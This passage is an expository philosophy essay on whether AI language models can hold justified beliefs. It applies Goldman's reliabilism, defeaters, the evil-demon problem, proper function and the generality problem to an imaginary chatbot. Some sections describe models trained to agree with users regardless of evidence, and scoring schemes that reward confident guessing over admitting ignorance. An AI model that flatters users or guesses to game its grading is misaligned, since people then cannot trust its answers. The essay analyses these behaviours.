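# Justified Belief in AI Systems: Internal Components and Ordinary Mental-State Vocabulary

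## Two questions about what an AI system is justified in believing

Justification is one of the main topics in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief. A belief is justified when someone holds it in an epistemically proper way, so a lucky guess is unjustified even when it is true. Philosophers developed their theories of justification with human believers in mind. Now that chatbots answer factual questions in fluent prose, some philosophers ask whether the same theories apply to machines.

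The essay *Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine* describes two cases. In the first, Alice is telling friends at dinner about her coming trip to Italy and mentions that she will fly to Rome, the capital. In the second, Bob is testing ChatAI, an imaginary large language model. He types "What is the capital of Italy?" and the model outputs a sentence naming Rome. Hardly anyone would deny that Alice's belief is justified. It is much less clear whether ChatAI has a justified belief, or any belief at all, even though its answer expresses the same proposition and is just as correct.

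The first question is whether ChatAI's parts and what they do can explain what would make it justified in believing something. The second is whether words such as "believes" and "knows", which people developed to describe one another, are adequate for judging what ChatAI has got right.

The essay defends the comparison with an analogy from biology. Astrobiology and research on artificial life have helped biologists drop assumptions based only on life on Earth, and studying AI might do the same for theories of knowledge based only on human examples. This seems a fair reason to look at machines. But a machine can be used to test a theory of justified belief only if it has something the theory applies to, and whether ChatAI does is disputed.

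### Belief, truth, justification and knowledge

A belief is a state of taking a proposition to be true, and it normally guides inference and action. Alice believes that Rome is the capital of Italy, so when she wants to fly to the capital, she books a flight to Rome. If a friend tells her that the Italian parliament sits in the capital, she concludes that it sits in Rome. Philosophers class belief, like desire and doubt, as a propositional attitude, meaning a mental state directed at a proposition. Whether Alice's belief is true depends on which city is Italy's capital, not on her state of mind.

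A true belief can lack justification. Someone who knows nothing about a topic may still guess the right answer. The essay also describes a game in which the aim is to answer wrongly, and an ignorant player picks an answer that she thinks is false but that turns out to be true. Similarly, if a program answers "Rome" by picking at random from a stored list, nobody would call the answer justified.

A justified belief can also be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of physicists in the late 1700s, who were plausibly justified in believing Newton's theory even though Einstein later showed it was wrong. Most philosophers now accept that justification is fallible in this way. So a single wrong answer from ChatAI would not prove that it lacked justification, any more than the right answer about Rome proves that it had some.

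On the traditional account, a person knows a proposition when it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified. Gettier cases, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, show that these three conditions are not enough. For example, a normally reliable clock has stopped at three, and you happen to look at it at exactly three o'clock. Your belief about the time is true and justified, but you got it right by luck, so it does not seem to be knowledge.

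Having good grounds for a proposition also differs from believing it on those grounds. In the essay, Alice's uncle tells her that he is about to move to the capital of Italy, and a few weeks later she receives a letter from him with a Rome postmark. She infers that Rome is the capital. A cousin, Carla, might hear the same remark and receive a similar letter but never connect the two, and believe that Rome is the capital because the name sounds grand. Philosophers would say that Carla has propositional justification, because she has good grounds for her belief, but lacks doxastic justification, because her belief does not rest on them. Her belief lacks the relation to those grounds that philosophers call *basing*, which connects a belief to the reasons for which someone holds it.

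A chatbot can show a similar gap. Suppose that Bob pastes an encyclopedia article about Italy into his prompt and adds that he is fairly sure the answer is Rome. ChatAI outputs "Rome". The article may have led to this answer, or training may have made the model prone to agree with users. In the second case, it would have answered "Milan" if Bob had suggested Milan, even with the article in the prompt. The output is "Rome" either way, so someone has to vary the prompt or look inside the model to tell which explanation is right.

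### Naturalist accounts, internalism and externalism

A naturalist account of justification states the conditions for justification in factual terms open to science, without evaluative terms such as "reasonable". The rule "a belief is justified when it is reasonable to hold it" is not naturalist, because "reasonable" needs explaining as much as "justified" does. On Alvin Goldman's theory, a belief is justified when the type of process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. This account is naturalist because how often a process yields true beliefs is a matter of fact.

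This difference reflects a disagreement about what justification is for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a guidance model, in which justification helps people choose which beliefs to form and which to reject. Philosophers in this tradition, such as René Descartes and W. K. Clifford, tied justification to intellectual duty. The naturalistic model instead treats justification as a feature of human psychology. On this model, the conditions for forming justified beliefs are largely outside the believer's access and control, and psychology and cognitive science should inform any account of them. Applying the naturalistic model to ChatAI means replacing psychology with the study of the network's internals.

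A second division is between internalists, who hold that justification depends only on what is within the believer's perspective or awareness, and externalists, who deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes several versions of the dispute, which have quite different requirements for justification.

The version philosophers discuss most is about access. An access internalist holds that Alice's belief is justified only if she could become aware, by reflection alone, of at least some essential part of what justifies it, such as her uncle's remark. The condition requires only that she could become aware of it, because most of what people know is stored knowledge. For example, a woman who learned at elementary school that Illinois was Abraham Lincoln's home state is hardly aware, years later, of what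 that knowledge now rests on. Some internalists also require that Alice could become aware *that* the remark is part of her justification. An access externalist allows that a belief can be justified even if the believer could never discover its basis by reflection.

Mentalism is another internalist view, on which only the believer's own mental states can justify a belief. Its externalist opponents hold that other things can too, such as the actual track record of the process that led Alice from the postmark to her conclusion. Internalists and externalists also disagree about the concept of justification itself. Some internalists analyse it as fulfilling intellectual duties, and externalists on this point analyse it in other terms.

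All of this concerns justified belief. Another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry treats the debate about knowledge separately. The main issue in that debate is whether knowledge requires any condition that depends wholly on the thinker and her perspective. Someone could deny that it does and still be an internalist about justification.

Naturalism and externalism often go together, but neither requires the other. A naturalist account can include an access condition, because whether Alice could recall the letter on reflection is a psychological fact. Some internalists also treat justification as a descriptive fact about a person's beliefs, without appealing to duty; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Earl Conee and Richard Feldman as examples.

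*Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine* concludes that the parallel between Alice and ChatAI holds only for an externalist, unless one is willing to address whether machines have minds and can reflect on their reasons. It then recommends externalism on metaphysical grounds. It argues that human thought must be as mechanistic and material as anything that happens in a machine, so once machine processes resemble human ones closely enough, the basis for justification must hold for both or for neither.

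That premise supports less than it may seem to, because a materialist can be an internalist. Alice's reflection on her uncle's letter is presumably a physical process, and ChatAI may lack a process of that kind. Externalism also leaves open the question of whether ChatAI has mental states. Goldman's theory is about justified *belief*, but the essay's verdict is about ChatAI's outputs, which are not beliefs. If Bob asks for a comic scene in which a confused tourist names the capital of Italy, the model may well output "Milan", and nobody would take this as a sign that ChatAI believes Milan is the capital.

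### The parts of a language model

Here, a component is any part of a system that someone can describe without mental terms, such as a weight matrix, an activation pattern, a circuit, a module or an attached tool. Philosophers sometimes also call belief, truth and justification the "components" of knowledge. This report uses "conditions" for these because they are requirements in a definition. Truth, for example, is a condition on knowing that Rome is the capital, but it is not a part of Alice or of ChatAI.

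A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text. It consists mostly of weights, often billions of numbers, arranged in matrices. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would give the actual next token a higher probability.

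The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. When Bob types his question, the software turns it into numbers and passes them through many layers, each of which uses its weights to compute new numbers from the ones it receives. These intermediate numbers are the activations. The network computes new activations for each prompt, so the question about Italy and a question about France produce different activations from the same weights. The last layer produces probabilities for the next token. The software selects a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

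Two additions matter for the arguments about justification. First, developers train the network further on feedback. People or automatic checks grade its answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of answer that score well. If graders reward agreeable answers as well as accurate ones, the weights come to favour both. Second, developers attach tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. The model outputs a query, and other software runs it and adds the result to the prompt. ChatAI's "Rome" might therefore come from the weights alone or from a web page the software has just fetched, and it is debatable whether the name "ChatAI" covers only the network or the network together with its tools.

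Researchers have two main ways of examining a network's internals that bear on belief. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as the truth of a sentence, from the network's activations. Researchers run sentences labelled true or false through the network, record the activations at some layer, train the classifier to separate the two groups, and test it on new sentences. If it succeeds, the activations carry information that the classifier can use to predict truth. It remains open whether the network uses that information to produce its answers.

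A feature is a pattern of activation inside the network that corresponds to some property of the text, and a circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out an identifiable step of the network's computation. Researchers can test a suspected circuit by changing its features. For example, if they suspect that a circuit leads from the features for "Italy" and "capital" to the output "Rome", they can replace the "Italy" feature with the one for "France", leave Bob's question unchanged, and see whether the answer changes to "Paris". If it does, they have evidence about what produced the answer, which a probe alone does not give.

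### Bob's justification and ChatAI's

Suppose that Bob did not know the capital of Italy and now believes that it is Rome because ChatAI's answer named it. Whether *Bob's* belief is justified is a question about a human being who relies on a machine. Computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and others developed for computer simulations and later extended to machine learning, offers one answer. It holds that people are justified in believing a computer's results when a reliable process produced them. Signs of reliability include software tests, a record of past success and expert judgement. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, also considers the user's side, using theories of testimony, the knowledge that people gain from what others tell them, and argues that machines that speak challenge the human-centred assumptions of those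 theories.

Bob can be justified in believing ChatAI's answer when ChatAI is not, and the reverse is also possible. A good thermometer gives people justified beliefs about the temperature but has no beliefs itself, and ChatAI might be similar. Even if ChatAI had a justified belief about Rome, Bob could lack justification for accepting its answer, for example because a usually trustworthy friend has wrongly told him that someone tampered with the model. Evidence that users may rely on a system therefore does not settle whether the system itself has justified beliefs, which is the subject here.

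### Why the two questions need separate answers

The first question is whether a component analysis can succeed, meaning an account of when a system's belief is justified that cites the states and processes of its components. The second is whether ordinary mental-state vocabulary is adequate for the system. This vocabulary, which philosophers also call folk psychology, consists of the everyday words for minds and the assumptions that go with them. One such assumption is that someone who believes something will normally stand by it when the question is reworded.

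An engineer might trace ChatAI's answer to a circuit for retrieving capitals and find that the circuit gets nearly every country right. She attributes the good standing of the resulting state to the circuit's reliability, but she won't call the state a belief, because the answer changes when Bob asks in another language or expresses mild doubt. She would rather coin a new term for the state and keep the analysis. She can do this without being an eliminativist, someone who thinks that the states named by ordinary mental-state vocabulary do not exist, since she may be quite sure that Alice has beliefs. But she does need to explain why the standing she describes should still be called "justification" when the state that has it is not a belief.

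Her colleague works on a later version of the model, which gives the same answer however Bob words the question. When Bob asks for help planning a visit to the Italian parliament, it suggests hotels in Rome. The colleague says that this model believes that Rome is the capital, and he means it literally, but he still rejects component analysis. He thinks a belief is justified only if the evidence supports it, and that "supports" is an evaluative term that no description of weights and circuits can replace. He argues that an investigator could list every component involved in the step from evidence to answer and would still have to judge whether it was a good step. He would say the same about Alice, her neurons and the letter from Rome.

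## Justification as the product of a reliable or well-designed process

The engineer's colleague thinks that "supports" is an evaluative term and that no description of weights and circuits can replace it. One response is to stop looking for a replacement and study how people actually get from evidence to belief. Quine (1969) proposed this for epistemology as a whole in *Epistemology Naturalized*. Earlier philosophers had hoped to derive science from sense experience by defining physical terms in sensory ones and then proving scientific statements from observations. Quine argued that neither step could succeed. A single scientific statement usually has no sensory consequences of its own, so it can't be translated into sensory terms. Even a modest generalization covers more cases than anyone has observed, so observations can't prove it. He suggested that philosophers "settle for psychology".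 An investigator would control what stimulates a person's senses, record how the person then describes the world, and study how one leads to the other.

This uses science to examine the basis of science, which is circular. Quine accepted the circularity because he was no longer trying to prove science from something more certain.

His programme suits ChatAI rather well. Researchers can control every character of a model's input and record every activation on the way to its output, which no psychologist can do with Alice. But even if they traced in full how the training text and Bob's question led to the answer "Rome", it isn't obvious that they would know whether the model was justified in believing it.

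Kim (1988), in *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?*, argued that psychologists would face the same problem with a human subject. The causal patterns Quine wanted to study vary with how each species processes information, and Kim allowed that some of these species might not be biological. The strength of the evidence for a hypothesis does not vary this way. A Rome postmark supports Alice's conclusion to the same degree whether the letter's reader is Alice, a machine, or a creature that always ignores postmarks. Kim concluded that Quine had dropped the question of what we ought to believe, and with it the concepts of justification and knowledge.

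Kim also argued that Quine could not even keep the concept of belief. To find out what a subject believes, we have to interpret what the subject says and does, which requires assuming from the start that the subject's beliefs mostly fit together and fit the evidence. In his view, psychologists could not avoid this by studying neural states instead. They would either have to identify the relevant states by their correlation with beliefs, which still requires interpreting the subject, or leave belief out altogether. A researcher trying to identify ChatAI's beliefs from its activations would face the same choice.

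Whether Quine meant to abandon norms is disputed. *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"* points out that, from his early work to his late work, he pursued questions about how we should form beliefs. Few naturalists now hold the view he seemed to present in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology*. Most keep justification as a norm and try to state in factual terms when a belief meets it.

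Kim did not dispute that. He thought any criterion of justification must be factual, and he compared justification to G. E. Moore's view of goodness. Moore held that nobody can define "good" in natural terms, but that whether a thing is good depends on its natural properties. Similarly, the colleague may be right that "supports" has no definition in terms of circuits, but a component analysis could still state the facts on which support depends.

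### Goldman's theory

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) set out to explain "justified" without using other epistemic terms. He allowed terms such as "believes", "is true" and "causes", and ruled out "has good grounds" and "has reason to believe". His model was act-utilitarianism, which explains the moral term "right" using the non-moral term "happiness" by holding that an action is right if and only if it produces at least as much net happiness as any alternative.

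Since "believes" is one of the permitted terms, applying the theory to ChatAI means supposing that it believes Rome is the capital of Italy.

Goldman first considered older proposals that ignore where a belief comes from. One counts a belief as justified if the believer is unable to doubt it. But during the Watergate affair, someone might have been so dazzled by the presidency that no evidence could shake his trust in Richard Nixon, and this would not have made his trust justified. A belief that could not possibly be false can also be unjustified, as when Nelson, in another of Goldman's examples, believes a complicated mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning.

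Goldman traced unjustified beliefs to bad causes such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, which often lead to error. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He proposed that the reliability of the process behind a belief determines whether the belief is justified, a theory now known as process reliabilism. He defined a process as a type of operation that turns inputs into beliefs. It has to be a type because a single event has no success rate. The difficulty of saying which type counts is called the generality problem. Goldman did not require perfect reliability, but he set no exact threshold.

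He also left open whether a process's reliability depends on how often it has succeeded or how often it would succeed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives a case in which the difference matters. A man blind from birth gains perfect sight through surgery, sees a stuffed cat, takes it for a real one, and dies of fright. His vision produced only one belief, which was false, but it would be odd to call his vision unreliable. Likewise, if a model has answered only one question since its release, that answer alone does not settle whether the model is reliable.

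Under Goldman's first main clause, a belief is justified if it results directly from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as input. Alice's perception of the postmark, for example, takes in light and produces the belief that the letter is from Rome. The closest equivalent in ChatAI is the step from the characters of Bob's prompt to a state that represents what he is asking. An investigator could test this step's reliability by giving the model many differently worded questions and counting how often it gets the topic right.

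Alice's inference about the capital is different, because it starts from other beliefs. Sound reasoning from false premises will often end in falsehood, and that is no fault of the reasoning. So Goldman's second clause requires only *conditional* reliability:

Pr(the resulting belief is true, given that the input beliefs are true) is high.

The clause also requires the input beliefs to be justified. Suppose Bob pastes in an article that places the Italian parliament in Rome, and ChatAI combines this with a stored belief that the parliament sits in the capital to conclude that Rome is the capital. This conclusion is justified if inferences of this type rarely lead from true beliefs to false ones and if both starting beliefs are justified. Under a final clause, no other beliefs are justified. Every justified belief can therefore be traced back through one or more chains of reliable processes,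 each starting with a process that takes no beliefs as input.

Goldman's reliability requirement applies to each step of reasoning rather than to the whole chain, and he admitted in a note that this causes trouble. Suppose a model reasons in twenty steps, each with a 95 percent chance of preserving truth. If the errors are independent and no later step corrects an earlier one, the chance that it makes none is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. The conclusion counts as justified because each step is reliable enough, although the reasoning probably contains a mistake. Goldman replied that he was describing the ordinary concept of justification, which people formed without thinking about such chains, and that a philosopher with other aims could strengthen the clauses. They should probably be strengthened for systems that produce long chains of reasoning.

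*Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine* first presents process reliabilism without the second clause. It then raises the difficulty that if Alice's uncle is wrong about the capital and moves to another city, the same good reasoning leads her to a false belief. The essay therefore requires that the premises of a reliable process be justified as well. Goldman's second clause already contains this requirement. His first clause also lets the chain of premises stop, as the essay recognises in discussing his later work.

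Alice can be justified even though her uncle was mistaken, because Goldman's clause requires the inputs to be justified but not to be true. If her uncle can normally be trusted about his own plans, her belief that he is moving to the capital is justified, and so is the false conclusion she draws from it.

The essay then treats biased training data as the machine's version of a bad premise. But a sentence in a training file is not one of ChatAI's beliefs. A document saying that Milan is the capital can affect the weights without the model having any belief about that document. If training produces beliefs from text, it belongs under the first clause, and the test is how many of the resulting beliefs are true.

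### Defeaters

The two clauses do not account for cases in which someone ignores good evidence against a belief. In Goldman's example, Jones's parents tell him, falsely but convincingly, that he had amnesia as a child and that almost all his apparent memories of being seven are mistaken. Jones has strong reason to trust his parents, but he goes on believing the memories. The memories are accurate and come from a reliable process, yet he does not seem justified in believing them.

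Goldman rejected the further requirement that Jones also have a reliably formed belief that his memory is reliable. Animals and young children have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from, and he thought they could still have justified beliefs. He instead required that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led him not to hold the belief if he had used it as well. Jones could have thought through what his parents told him, and he would then have suspended judgement. That available process is a *defeater*, which means it removes the justification his belief would otherwise have.

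Suppose, similarly, that ChatAI's developers state in the prompt that a fault has scrambled the model's information about capitals. The statement is false, but the developers are usually right. ChatAI still answers "Rome". If it would have withheld that answer after reasoning through the statement step by step, its belief is defeated. This is easier to check for ChatAI than for Jones, because an engineer can restore the same starting state and run the model again with this reasoning added.

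The condition covers only reliable processes. A tendency to give in whenever a user sounds doubtful would also have made ChatAI drop its belief about Rome, but that tendency is not reliable, so it does not defeat the belief's justification.

It is harder to say which processes are "available". Goldman wondered whether scientific methods were available to people who lived before science. He mainly had in mind recalling and assessing evidence one already has, and he did not want to require new evidence for every belief. On this reading, a web search would not count as available, while further reasoning about the prompt would. But some chatbots reason further only when the user selects a setting, and it is unclear whether a process that depends on Bob's choice is available to ChatAI.

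The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) notes that critics have found other faults in this account of defeat. It also describes cases, such as Norman the clairvoyant, that are meant to show that a reliable process is not enough for justification.

### Whether the belief forms in training or in answering

Which of Goldman's clauses applies to the answer "Rome" depends on when ChatAI formed the belief. It may have believed this since training, which fitted the weights to many sentences about Rome. If so, answering Bob is a kind of remembering. Goldman treated memory as a process that takes an earlier belief as input, such as the belief that Lincoln was born in 1809, and produces the same belief later. His second clause would therefore apply, so retrieval has to be conditionally reliable and the stored belief has to be justified already, which depends on whether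 training is a reliable way of forming beliefs.

Alternatively, the weights may be like the wiring of Alice's visual system, which is not a set of beliefs. On this view, the belief arises when ChatAI processes Bob's question. Neither the question nor the weights are beliefs, so the first clause applies, and justification depends on how often this kind of answering leads to true beliefs. Training is not part of that process, though it explains why the model can answer, much as evolution explains why Alice can see.

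Some of what Goldman wrote favours this second view. With some hesitation, he restricted belief-forming processes to operations inside the believer, because he thought justification depends on how well someone handles the information they receive. The training algorithm is separate software that changes the network from outside, and it has normally stopped running before Bob arrives.

Unlike evolution, however, training shapes the model's answers about particular facts. It alters the weights in response to sentences about Rome, and if those sentences had named Milan as Italy's capital, the model would now answer "Milan". Evolution gave Alice eyes, but it did not give her a belief about the capital of Italy. For particular facts, then, training seems more like learning and memory than like evolution, provided that the weights hold beliefs at all. When the model takes a fact from a pasted article,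 the belief surely begins with the prompt.

Goldman held that a belief can stay justified through memory long after the believer has forgotten why he formed it, as long as the original evidence was good. So if ChatAI does remember, its beliefs about Rome can be justified on his theory even though it can't say which documents it learned them from.

### Two identical weight files

A thought experiment separates the two views more sharply. One weight file comes from ordinary training, and a faulty random number generator produces an identical file by chance. This is logically possible, though for a network with a billion sixteen-bit weights the probability is one in 2 to the power of 16 billion. The two files produce the same answers to every question and the same results under any probe or circuit analysis.

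Goldman distinguished *historical* theories of justification from *current time-slice* theories, on which only the believer's state at the moment of belief counts. A current time-slice theory has to treat the two files alike. Goldman's own theory is historical, and whether it favours the trained file depends on when the belief began.

If the weights hold a standing belief about Rome, that belief came from a reliable process in the trained file but from a random number generator in the chance file. The chance file would be like an exact replica of Alice that lightning assembled a second ago, which seems to remember a letter from her uncle but never received one. If the belief instead forms during answering, the same process produces it in both files. Assuming that reliability depends on how often a process *would* succeed, both beliefs are then justified.

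If, as suggested above, a model remembers particular facts but not pasted articles, then the chance file is unjustified in believing that Rome is the capital when Bob simply asks. It is justified once he pastes in the encyclopedia article and the model draws its answer from that, because reading and inference then work as they do in the trained file.

If stored beliefs get their justification from training, a complete map of ChatAI's present circuits would not show whether they are justified. Component analysis would also need a record of how the weights were trained. Copying the trained file to another server would not change whether the beliefs are justified, because the copy's contents still depend on the original training.

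### The new evil demon

A theory based on reliability must also specify where a process has to be reliable. Several philosophers, including Stewart Cohen, raised this issue for reliabilism in 1984 and 1985 with what became known as the new evil demon problem. Suppose Anna has exactly the experiences and beliefs that you have, but a demon produces her experiences and the objects she seems to see do not exist. Her perception almost always leads to false beliefs, so the simplest form of reliabilism implies that her perceptual beliefs are unjustified. Yet she responds to the same experiences in the same way as you do, and most people find it hard to say that you are justified and she is not.

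Goldman had already considered a benevolent demon who makes wishes come true. Wishful thinking would be reliable in that demon's world, but few people would call the resulting beliefs justified. Goldman offered several replies without settling on one. Perhaps the process has to be reliable in an environment that nobody has arranged to fit or frustrate people's beliefs, or perhaps it has to be reliable in our world, wherever the believer is. He then noticed that wishful thinking might turn out to be reliable even in our world, if such a demon were about to start granting wishes, and suggested that our judgements about justification depend on what we *believe* about reliability.

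On Juan Comesaña's later account, "Anna's belief is justified" is true if it means that her process is reliable in our world, but false if it means that her process is reliable in hers. Goldman also came to distinguish *strong* justification, which needs actual reliability, from *weak* justification, which a person can have by blamelessly using methods that her community considers reliable. Anna would be weakly justified, as would someone who relies on astrology in a society where everyone trusts it.

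Another version of the theory supposes that people keep mental lists of approved and disapproved processes, based on track records in the actual world, and call a belief justified when its source is on the approved list or resembles something there. Perception is on the approved list, so we approve of Anna's beliefs even after hearing about the demon. This is plausible as psychology, but it explains how people judge a belief, whereas Goldman originally asked what makes a belief justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that his appeal to what we believe starts to weaken the insight that justification depends on facts about reliability. The difference would be large for ChatAI, because one person might think its answers resemble remembering and another that they resemble guessing, and the two would then reach opposite verdicts on the same circuit.

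*Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine* compares the demon's world to *distribution shift*, in which a model is used on data unlike its training data. Guarantees about a trained model's accuracy usually assume that both sets of data come from the same distribution, so they no longer hold under distribution shift. The essay argues that perception is likewise reliable in our world and fails in a world outside its range. It concludes that Anna's failure should not surprise us and that reliabilism survives the objection.

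The comparison explains why a process can be excellent in one setting and useless in another, and it is a good reason to state a model's reliability for a particular range of questions. But it does not weaken the intuition that Anna is justified, because both sides of the dispute already agree that her perception is unreliable and disagree about whether she is justified anyway.

The cases also differ in what changes. In many examples of distribution shift, the inputs change, as when a model trained on daytime photographs has to classify pictures taken at night. Anna's inputs are the same as yours, but their connection to the truth has changed. In statistical notation, P(y | x), the probability of a correct answer given an input, has changed, while P(x), the probability of the input, has not.

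ChatAI could face a change of this kind. If Italy moved its capital to Milan the day after training ended, Bob's question would produce the same activations and the same answer, "Rome", but the answer would now be false. The model might still seem to handle its evidence exactly as well as it did the day before. That impression is a milder form of the intuition about Anna, and calling the move a distribution shift does not remove it.

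Jarrett Leplin's reply accommodates the intuition better. He called a method reliable if it would never produce false beliefs under *normal conditions*, meaning those typical of the occasions when one can use it. Anna's perception counts as reliable because her conditions are abnormal, so her beliefs can be justified. The essay groups Leplin's reply with Comesaña's as ways of limiting the range in which reliability counts, but it then stresses that Anna's processes fail, although Leplin's account supports the opposite verdict.

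David Christensen has questioned whether Leplin's standard is too high. Encyclopedias and our ability to recognize faces sometimes mislead us under normal conditions, yet most of us still consider them reliable. A language model would certainly fail a standard that allowed no errors. It is also unclear which conditions are normal for ChatAI, since people use the same model to check facts, write comic scenes and plan holidays.

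### Proper function

One way to identify the normal conditions for something is by its function. Ruth Millikan, who introduced the relevant idea of normal conditions in 1984, defined the function of a biological mechanism by its history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function, and their normal conditions are those in which earlier hearts managed to do it. A mechanism can have a function it rarely performs, as with sperm cells, very few of which reach an egg.

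Alvin Plantinga built a theory of knowledge on a related idea in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993). He used *warrant* to mean whatever turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it, and he distinguished it from justification, which he associated with intellectual duty. A belief has warrant when the believer's faculties are working properly in the kind of environment they were designed for. The part of the design that governs the belief must also aim at truth and be good enough that beliefs formed this way are very likely to be true.

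Plantinga's theory rules out some beliefs that are reliable only by accident. He imagined a brain lesion that causes many absurd beliefs and also causes the patient to believe that he has a brain lesion. That last belief is bound to be true, but it results from damage and nobody would call it knowledge. The theory also requires that the design behind a belief aim at truth, which rules out a different kind of case. A seriously ill patient may be far more confident of recovery than the statistics support, because such optimism helps people survive. Her mind may be working as it should, but the part of its design that produces this belief aims at survival rather than truth.

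The chance file does worse on both accounts than on Goldman's. It has no design and no history of selection, so nothing in it has a function, and even an answer it draws from Bob's article lacks warrant. Philosophers have long argued about the same consequence for human replicas, such as Donald Davidson's Swampman, whom lightning creates from a swamp. Some accept this consequence, and others take it as a reason to reject the theory.

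### What training rewards

The trained file does have a history of selection, but next-token training selects for predicting what people write, including their mistakes and fiction, rather than for truth. The algorithm penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Suppose that "the capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" 70 percent of the time in the training text and with "Sydney" 30 percent of the time, and that nothing earlier in the text distinguishes the two cases. The average penalty is then lowest when the network assigns exactly those probabilities, even though Canberra is always the right answer.

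Truth may still play a part. A circuit that leads from "Italy" and "capital" to "Rome" survived training because it lowered the penalty. It lowered the penalty because writers usually name Rome, and they do so because Rome is the capital. On an account like Millikan's, one could argue that tracking the truth about capitals is part of this circuit's function. The argument would not extend to a circuit that copies a common misconception or repeats the user's opinion. Different parts of one model may therefore have different functions, and asking whether ChatAI as a whole aims at truth may be too coarse.

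Later training on feedback can bring the aim closer to truth, if graders reward correct answers. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that rewarding correct answers also encourages guessing. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and admitting ignorance scores none, so guessing is the better policy for any p above zero.

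They proposed stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is more than zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model does better to answer only if it has more than a 75 percent chance of being right.

William James observed in the nineteenth century that seeking truth and avoiding error are separate goals, and that someone who cares only about seeking truth will believe too much. The usual scoring of AI systems rewards only truth-seeking. This may satisfy Plantinga's requirement that the design aim at truth, but a design that favours unlikely guesses will not meet his other requirement, that the resulting beliefs be very likely true.

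Kalai and colleagues also argued that next-token training would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong before any later training. The capital of Italy appears many times, so this argument gives no reason to doubt the model's answer about it.

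In September 2025, OpenAI, where several of the paper's authors worked, published a comparison of two of its models alongside the paper. The test used short factual questions chosen to be difficult. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined to answer 52 percent. The older model was slightly better by the usual measure of accuracy.

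Goldman's theory gives a different ranking because it counts only the beliefs that a process produces, and declining to answer produces none. About 24 percent of the answers o4-mini gave were right, compared with about 46 percent for gpt-5-thinking-mini. An answer need not express a belief, just as a student who guesses in an exam need not believe her guess. But if the answers did express beliefs, and if answering questions of this difficulty is the relevant process, neither model's beliefs were justified, because fewer than half of each model's answers were right.

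## Which internal process counts when reliability is measured

The verdict on OpenAI's two models depended on treating every answer in the test as the product of one process. Grouping the answers by subject, or by how the model arrived at them, would give different success rates. Conee and Feldman (1998) argued in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that reliabilists have no principled way to choose among such groupings.

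In Conee and Feldman's example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and believes that there is a maple near the house. Light reaches her eyes, neurons fire, and the belief forms. This sequence happens only once, so Goldman assigned reliability to types of process instead. But the sequence belongs to many types. Smith is forming a belief by sight, classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, since window glass is solid. Sight is fairly reliable, recognising maples by their leaves is probably more so, and identifying trees behind solid obstructions usually fails. Until reliabilists specify which type matters, their theory can't determine whether Smith's belief, or any other, is justified.

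This difficulty remains even though an engineer can repeat the computation that led ChatAI to answer "Rome". If the software always picks the most probable token, the model will answer "Rome" every time, and its 100 percent success rate will show only that Rome is the capital of Italy. To learn how reliable the process is, the engineer has to include other questions and decide which ones belong with Bob's.

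Conee and Feldman set three demands for a solution. It must be principled, so a reliabilist can't pick a type for each case after deciding whether the belief is justified. They compare this to explaining why horses win races by calling each winner "the suitable type" of horse. The chosen types must also have success rates that plausibly match how well justified the beliefs are. Finally, the solution must stay reliabilist. Sorting beliefs into those "based on adequate evidence" and those "based on inadequate evidence" might give sensible verdicts, but adequate evidence, rather than reliability, would explain them.

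They did not think everyday labels could meet these demands, because too many labels fit each case and most are too broad. For example, a quick glance can justify Smith in believing that there is a tree in the yard, but not that it has exactly 4,000 leaves. Scientific labels have the same problem, because one event can be an electrochemical, perceptual and visual process at once.

Choosing the narrowest possible type does not help either. If a type includes only processes that share every causally active feature, from the experience to the belief, all its members normally produce the same belief. Any process that leads to belief in a necessary truth then counts as perfectly reliable, however confused the reasoning. In another example from Conee and Feldman, Jones identifies elms by counting the notches on a leaf, dividing by six and checking whether he gets nine, which he considers the magic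 number for elms. If only elms have that number of notches, this narrow process never fails, although Jones is relying on superstition. Conee and Feldman called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

### A thousand questions about capitals

An invented example shows how the choice of process affects measured reliability. ChatAI answers 1,000 questions about the capitals of countries, states and provinces, and gets 950 right. An engineer finds that it recalled stored answers to 900 of the questions and guessed on the other 100. The example assumes that each answer expresses a belief.

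| Process | Answers | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answering | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 |
| Recalling | 900 | 891 | 0.99 |
| Guessing | 100 | 59 | 0.59 |

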